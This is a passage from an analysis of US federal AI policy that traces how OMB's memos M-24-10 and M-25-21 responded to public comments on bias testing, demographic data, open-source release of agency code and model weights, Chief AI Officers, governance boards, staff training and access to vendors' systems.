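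OMB did not adopt the comparison, but it provided some of the same relief by narrowing the rule on when agencies must stop using AI for decisions. M-24-10 requires this if an agency can't adequately mitigate a risk of "unlawful discrimination against protected classes". Agencies must still mitigate other disparities that reflect harmful bias or reduce equity, but failure to resolve these no longer rules out the AI by itself. The tool in the example could probably stay in use if the remaining 3-point gap did not create a legal risk.

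To assess whether an AI tool affects groups differently, agencies need to know which group people belong to, and many don't. The letter cites a review in which 21 of 25 agencies reported serious data problems when they tried to assess equity under an earlier executive order. It asks OMB to make it easier to collect demographic data under the Paperwork Reduction Act and to link records under the Privacy Act, which restricts how agencies use and share personal information. The letter's proposal to compare AI tools with existing disparities increases the need for this data, because agencies would first have to measure those disparities.

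Groups that otherwise wanted stricter rules agreed with them on this. CDT (2023) cited the same 21 agencies and backed similar changes, but insisted that missing data not become a "free pass". It quoted a government report in which employees "prefer to remain unaware" of bias because knowing about it could expose them to lawsuits. Both CDT and Upturn suggested estimating race from surnames and addresses, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau already does in some lending reviews. CDT acknowledged that such estimates can overstate or understate a disparity, but they often show its direction.

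OMB replied that changes to its guidance on the two laws were "beyond the scope of this memorandum". Other commenters had opposed collecting more personal data, and OMB chose to focus on data to which agencies already had "ready access". This limits the intrusion on privacy, but it also requires less of agencies that lack data on whom their systems fail. M-24-10 is not quite consistent with this reply, because it still directs every agency to look for significant disparities across demographic groups, with no exception for missing data.

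### The compliance deadline

OMB also gave agencies more time, moving the deadline from 1 August to 1 December 2024 after many commenters called the first date too aggressive and noted that further rules on buying AI were still to come. The RegLab authors did not ask for this extension. The only deadline they questioned was the 60 days for appointing a Chief AI Officer.

Agencies that needed more time had to request an extension before 15 October 2024 and could not renew it. About nine in ten covered uses had an extension by mid-December, so four more months were not enough for most of them.

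### The case for strong procedures

*Response to OMB's Artificial Intelligence Draft Memorandum* (Friedler and Chen, 2023), by two representatives of Data & Society, calls the draft's procedures "both achievable and necessary". The institute's full comment lists documented harms for many of the presumed uses, from false facial matches that led to arrests to software that wrongly accused students of cheating. It argues that OMB had in effect done the first risk assessment for the agencies, saving them work. It also urges OMB not to weaken the rule that agencies must stop using AI that fails the minimum practices, because otherwise they might keep using AI despite bad test results.

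CDT supported its argument with a study in which graduate-level computer scientists tried to identify the risks of an AI system and judged poorly who was in danger, what the harm was and what caused it. If trained people do badly at this, an official's impression that a tool is low-risk is weak evidence, and a fixed procedure is useful because it doesn't rely on that impression. This is a serious problem for the RegLab position, which depends on agencies telling risky tools from harmless ones. It is less serious for a tool that reads forms than for one that ranks or scores people.

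Upturn gave the best evidence that testing is useful. Tests of the models the tax service used to choose people for audits had revealed ways to reduce large racial disparities. One of the RegLab authors had helped measure those disparities, and the letter describes the work as a substantial effort, so the two sides agreed that such work is valuable and takes a lot of effort.

The two sides may have been closer on the other procedures too. Data & Society named six practices that agencies should never be able to waive, including impact assessments, real-world tests and checks for discrimination. Its list did not include the opt-out, individual notice, appeals or consultation, which the RegLab comments described as the most burdensome procedures. A memo that required testing but made the individual procedures more flexible might have given both sides much of what they wanted.

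### What M-25-21 kept

M-25-21 sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals and consultation. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the guidance as similar to its predecessor. The Federation of American Scientists also sees similar elements, but a more flexible model that leaves more to the agencies. These descriptions are fair for the memo as a whole, but less so for the five procedures that the RegLab authors had disputed.

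Two of these procedures remain. People harmed by an AI-enabled decision should still get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies must still consult end users and the public where appropriate, but they no longer have M-24-10's specific duty towards underserved communities.

OMB has dropped the opt-out, the duty to notify people of adverse decisions and the accompanying clause on explanations. It has also dropped the separate tests for disparities between demographic groups, so it no longer tells agencies to measure whether a tool makes more mistakes about one group than another. Agencies must still consider discrimination to some extent, because the impact assessment focuses on privacy and civil rights, among other things, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. Existing laws on discrimination and on giving reasons still apply.

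This goes well beyond what the letter requested. The letter applauded the requirement to find and mitigate bias, and called for better data so that agencies could meet it. It asked OMB to clarify the notice requirement, not to abolish it. Without notice, a claimant can still appeal against a denial, but someone who doesn't know that AI was involved has no particular reason to ask whether it misread the file.

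## Open-source code, staff and money

Publishing the code of a government AI system lets outsiders find its mistakes, even if claimants never hear that the system exists. Ho, Liang and their five co-signatories relied partly on this argument in their letter on open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use, change and pass on. The draft memo had no section on sharing code, so they built their case on one sentence in which Young advised agencies to give AI developers access to "software tools, open-source libraries" and other things they need to build applications quickly.

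That sentence covers agencies' use of other people's open-source code, not the publication of their own. The signatories supported it but wanted OMB to link the memo explicitly to an older policy that covers publication.

### The 2016 policy

OMB's *Federal Source Code Policy* (M-16-21, 2016) requires agencies to share new custom-developed code with one another, with limited exceptions. Custom-developed code is code that government employees write as part of their job, or that the government pays a contractor to produce. OMB also set up a three-year pilot in which each agency had to release at least 20% of its new custom code as open source.

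In M-16-21, OMB told agencies to consider open-source and proprietary software equally, "free of preconceived preferences". The signatories instead described the policy as saying that agencies "should default to open source when developing or acquiring code". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and 18F, a digital services team in the General Services Administration, did default to open source, and OMB cited them as examples. The signatories also did not mention that the policy's pilot was due to expire in August 2019 unless OMB extended it. Agencies could commission custom code only after looking for a suitable federal or commercial product. Merely citing M-16-21 would have given the new memo useful definitions and exceptions, but not much of a duty to publish code.

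### The case for open code

The best-supported argument for open-source code is that other government bodies can reuse it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau built a website for reading and commenting on proposed regulations, and the federal firearms bureau adopted a version of it. Philadelphia and Boulder reused the code of a federal site that shows how people use government web pages. A benefits agency that builds good software for reading forms could presumably save other agencies work by sharing the code.

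On security, the signatories quoted a programmers' saying, "With enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and rejected the idea that a system is safer if attackers can't see how it works. They added that open research had already exposed vulnerabilities and biases in large AI models. The argument is persuasive for a library that thousands of programmers use, but less so for a tool that sorts one agency's disability files, because few outsiders have a reason to read its code.

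AI complicates open-source release because much of a model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. If an agency publishes the code for a model that flags doubtful claims but keeps the weights secret, outsiders can check how the developers built the model but can't run it on test claims to see whom it flags. Publishing the weights too would let both researchers and fraudsters run that test.

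The signatories acknowledged in a footnote that the openness of a foundation model (a large general-purpose model like those behind chatbots) depends on its weights, data, documentation and computing needs as well as its code. They limited their letter to code and argued that worries about a few large models should not weaken the general commitment to openness, since the "vast majority" of federal AI applications were not of that kind.

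For this they cited the study of federal agencies that Ho and Cuéllar had helped lead, which they dated to 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The claim was plausible in 2023, though the evidence was old, and it is probably less true now. In 2025 OMB told agencies to write policies on generative AI within 270 days, which would make little sense if hardly any of them used it. The total of 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventories doesn't show whether the claim still holds, because a small classifier and a chatbot each count as one use.

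### What agencies must publish

Young added a section to M-24-10 requiring agencies to share their custom-developed code for AI applications in active use, "including models and model weights". They must release and maintain it as open source in a public repository unless an exception applies. This goes well beyond the letter, which proposed a link to existing policy and did not cover weights. It also goes beyond the 20% pilot, because it covers all such code by default. Young took the definition of custom-developed code from M-16-21 and referred agencies to that memo for guidance.

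The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) attributed the change to commenters who considered open approaches "critical for responsible, accountable, and transparent use of AI", a phrase that also appears in the open-source letter. OMB also noted that some commenters wanted the memo to rely explicitly on M-16-21. OMB named no commenters, and others may have asked for the same thing, but it almost certainly had this letter in mind.

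An agency may withhold code if:

- a law or regulation restricts sharing, such as patent law, export controls or the rules on classified information;
- sharing would create an identifiable risk to national security, confidential government information, privacy, or the public's rights or safety;
- a contract prevents the agency from sharing;
- sharing would create an identifiable risk to the agency's mission, programmes or operations, or to the security of its systems or staff.

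Most of this list comes from M-16-21, but the contract exception is new and may matter most. Under the 2016 policy, an agency that paid for custom code had to obtain at least the right to share it across government. Young only encouraged agencies to buy custom AI code on terms that allow public release. An agency in a hurry that accepts a vendor's terms forbidding publication is exempt from publishing the code. Ordinary commercial products, such as a chatbot licensed from a company, are outside the duty because they are not custom-developed.

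The exception for agency operations is also broad, because the risk must be identifiable but need not be large. It gives an agency a good reason to withhold a fraud-detection model, but a cautious official could identify some risk in publishing almost anything. The RegLab argument about incentives applies here too, because an official is more likely to get in trouble for publishing a model that leaks personal data than for keeping a harmless one private. M-16-21 required an agency's chief information officer to approve and document each exception to sharing within government, and required the agency to give OMB a short justification. Young did not repeat those requirements in the new section.

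Young limited the exceptions in other ways. An agency that can't release a whole project should still release what it can, such as the data it used to evaluate a model, or share the model within government. Young also advised agencies to assess how likely each model is to reveal its training data rather than assume the model is as sensitive as the data, so a model trained on medical records is not automatically exempt.

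Other commenters wanted agencies to publish the source code and training data of their AI systems, with no option to refuse. The Office of Management and Budget rejected this because it could conflict with existing limits on publishing personal, classified and law enforcement information.

OMB's M-25-21 still requires agencies to share custom AI code, models and weights across the federal government, with the same four exceptions, but they now have to release code to the public only "where practicable". The section also omits the advice on partial release and on buying code that agencies can publish. OMB justifies sharing mainly as a way to save taxpayers' money, so more remains of the case for reuse than of the case for scrutiny. Programmers at other agencies can still examine a model, but academics and journalists may not be able to. The letter's specific request survives in a modest form,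 since M-25-21 still takes its definitions of custom-developed code and open-source software from M-16-21.

### Chief AI Officers

Published code helps an agency only if it has people who can use and maintain it. The Stanford RegLab authors made this a large part of their case for state capacity, in which they also warned that Chief AI Officers would need more than a title.

M-24-10 gives the officers formal authority. In large agencies the officer must hold a senior executive post or its equivalent, and in every agency the officer must be senior enough to deal regularly with the deputy secretary or equivalent. Most of this was already in the draft. Young told agency heads to consider what resources the work would need, and to reprioritise existing funds or request more through the budget. The officers were to advise their agency's chief financial officer on costs and investment priorities.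 None of these provisions guarantees an officer any staff. Congress decides how much money agencies get, so OMB could hardly have promised more in a memo, but it could have set a minimum for staff or time.

The final memo, M-24-10, moved slightly the other way on how much of the officer's time should go to AI. The draft required AI to be the officer's "primary role" at large agencies, while the final version requires only that it be "a primary role". Young also added chief information officers to the examples of officials who could take the job. Some commenters had accepted such double appointments only as a temporary measure. The Office of Management and Budget replied that agencies differ greatly in size, budget and expertise. That is a fair reason to let a tiny agency combine the jobs, but not a very good one for large departments.

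The RegLab and HAI comments also asked for more than 60 days for agencies that needed to recruit someone. OMB kept the deadline, probably because it had little choice: Biden had set it in Executive Order 14110. A short deadline favours existing agency staff, who are likely to have another job to do.

M-25-21 again gave agencies 60 days, this time to retain or appoint an officer. OMB dropped the requirement that AI be a primary role for the officer and lowered the minimum rank at smaller agencies by one grade. It told agencies to "allocate appropriate resources and responsibilities", but let them decide what was appropriate.

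### Governance boards

The draft required large agencies to set up boards of senior officials to oversee their AI. The Stanford RegLab and HAI comments asked OMB to explicitly include operations staff, because people who process cases often know where AI would help. The comments said that innovation teams at the Social Security Administration had used such knowledge to find "easy wins" for machine learning.

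The request was partly unnecessary, because Young's draft already gave seats to officials responsible for implementing AI in an agency's programme offices, and M-24-10 kept those seats. But these officials are senior and may not work closely with the people who read the files. M-25-21 requires their presence only "when relevant", which is less than the commenters wanted.

They also asked OMB to let outsiders sit on the boards, for example as temporary government employees, because many agencies lacked their own experts on generative AI or data ethics. Young encouraged boards to consult external experts but did not offer them seats, so these experts can advise a board but have no say in its decisions. M-25-21 is slightly firmer, requiring agencies to ensure that their boards consult experts "as needed and appropriate".

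The draft required the boards to meet at least every quarter. M-24-10 required the full boards to meet only twice a year, and M-25-21 sets no frequency.

### Training and in-house staff

The Stanford RegLab authors welcomed the Biden administration's plan to hire more AI specialists, but thought it would fail unless agencies also trained the staff they had. Federal training on AI had begun with officials who buy technology, and the authors wanted it extended to much more of the civil service. They also recommended partnerships with universities, citing RegLab's own work with the Labor Department, the University of Chicago's work on environmental inspections and Carnegie Mellon's on cybersecurity. The examples are relevant, although RegLab stood to benefit from the recommendation.

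OMB largely agreed about training. The draft had already advised agencies to train their employees, and M-24-10 kept that advice in a new section on talent. OMB also told each agency to name an AI Talent Lead to track hiring and report on it to the agency's leadership. The section does not mention university partnerships. Nearly all of it describes what agencies "should" do, so an agency with no training budget could skip the training without breaking a rule.

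RegLab and HAI felt more strongly about contractors. They hoped that most new money would go to internal staff, and feared that agencies would otherwise keep relying on vendors for work that was becoming central to their operations. They argued that the people who design, pilot and evaluate an AI system need to understand the programme closely. They also criticised the habit of treating technology as a one-time purchase, because an AI system needs continual testing and adjustment after launch. If only the vendor's staff can adjust it, the agency has to go back to the vendor for each change.

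Other commenters proposed a presumption that agencies do their AI work in-house whenever feasible. The Office of Management and Budget declined, calling a broad rule on resourcing "impractical and intrusive" because agencies' uses of AI vary. The words "whenever feasible" would have met much of that objection, but the presumption would have achieved little in agencies that had not yet hired people to do the work.

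M-25-21 still strongly encourages agencies to recruit, develop and keep technical staff. It tells them to use existing government-wide training and to look for recruits who have already run AI systems in demanding settings. It no longer includes an AI Talent Lead, and it sets no hiring target. Yet the memo makes expertise more important, because agencies must let trained officials at the "lowest appropriate level" assess and accept the risks of AI. This could reduce the delays that the RegLab comments raised as a concern, but only if those officials understand the systems they approve.

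### Access to vendors' technology

The Stanford RegLab and HAI comments recommended that OMB help agencies obtain enough information from vendors to check their systems. This might include source code, model weights and training data. The comments accepted that intellectual property deserves some protection, but argued that an agency often can't oversee a system properly without examining it.

Young only partly met this request. M-24-10 advises agencies to obtain documents that describe a product's abilities, its known limitations and the origin of its data, but it does not tell them to demand the code or the weights. An agency without access to these must test the system another way, either by querying it and observing the answers or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back.

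The first method can work quite well. An agency can run a thousand old claims through a vendor's model and count the mistakes without seeing any code. It is harder for the agency to learn why the model makes those mistakes, or whether the next update will introduce new ones. The second method requires more trust, because the vendor tests its own product. Young told agencies to make sure that vendors don't train their systems on the test data.

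Opposing commenters had warned that disclosure could expose trade secrets. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) settled on "sufficient descriptive information" about data and left contract terms to separate guidance on buying AI. In M-25-21, OMB kept the same two ways of testing a closed system. The memo encourages agencies to document a product's limitations and the origin of its data "where practicable", and to consider contract terms that prevent dependence on one vendor. An agency that wants to see the code or the weights still has to negotiate for them itself, which takes in-house expertise that the RegLab authors thought agencies lacked.
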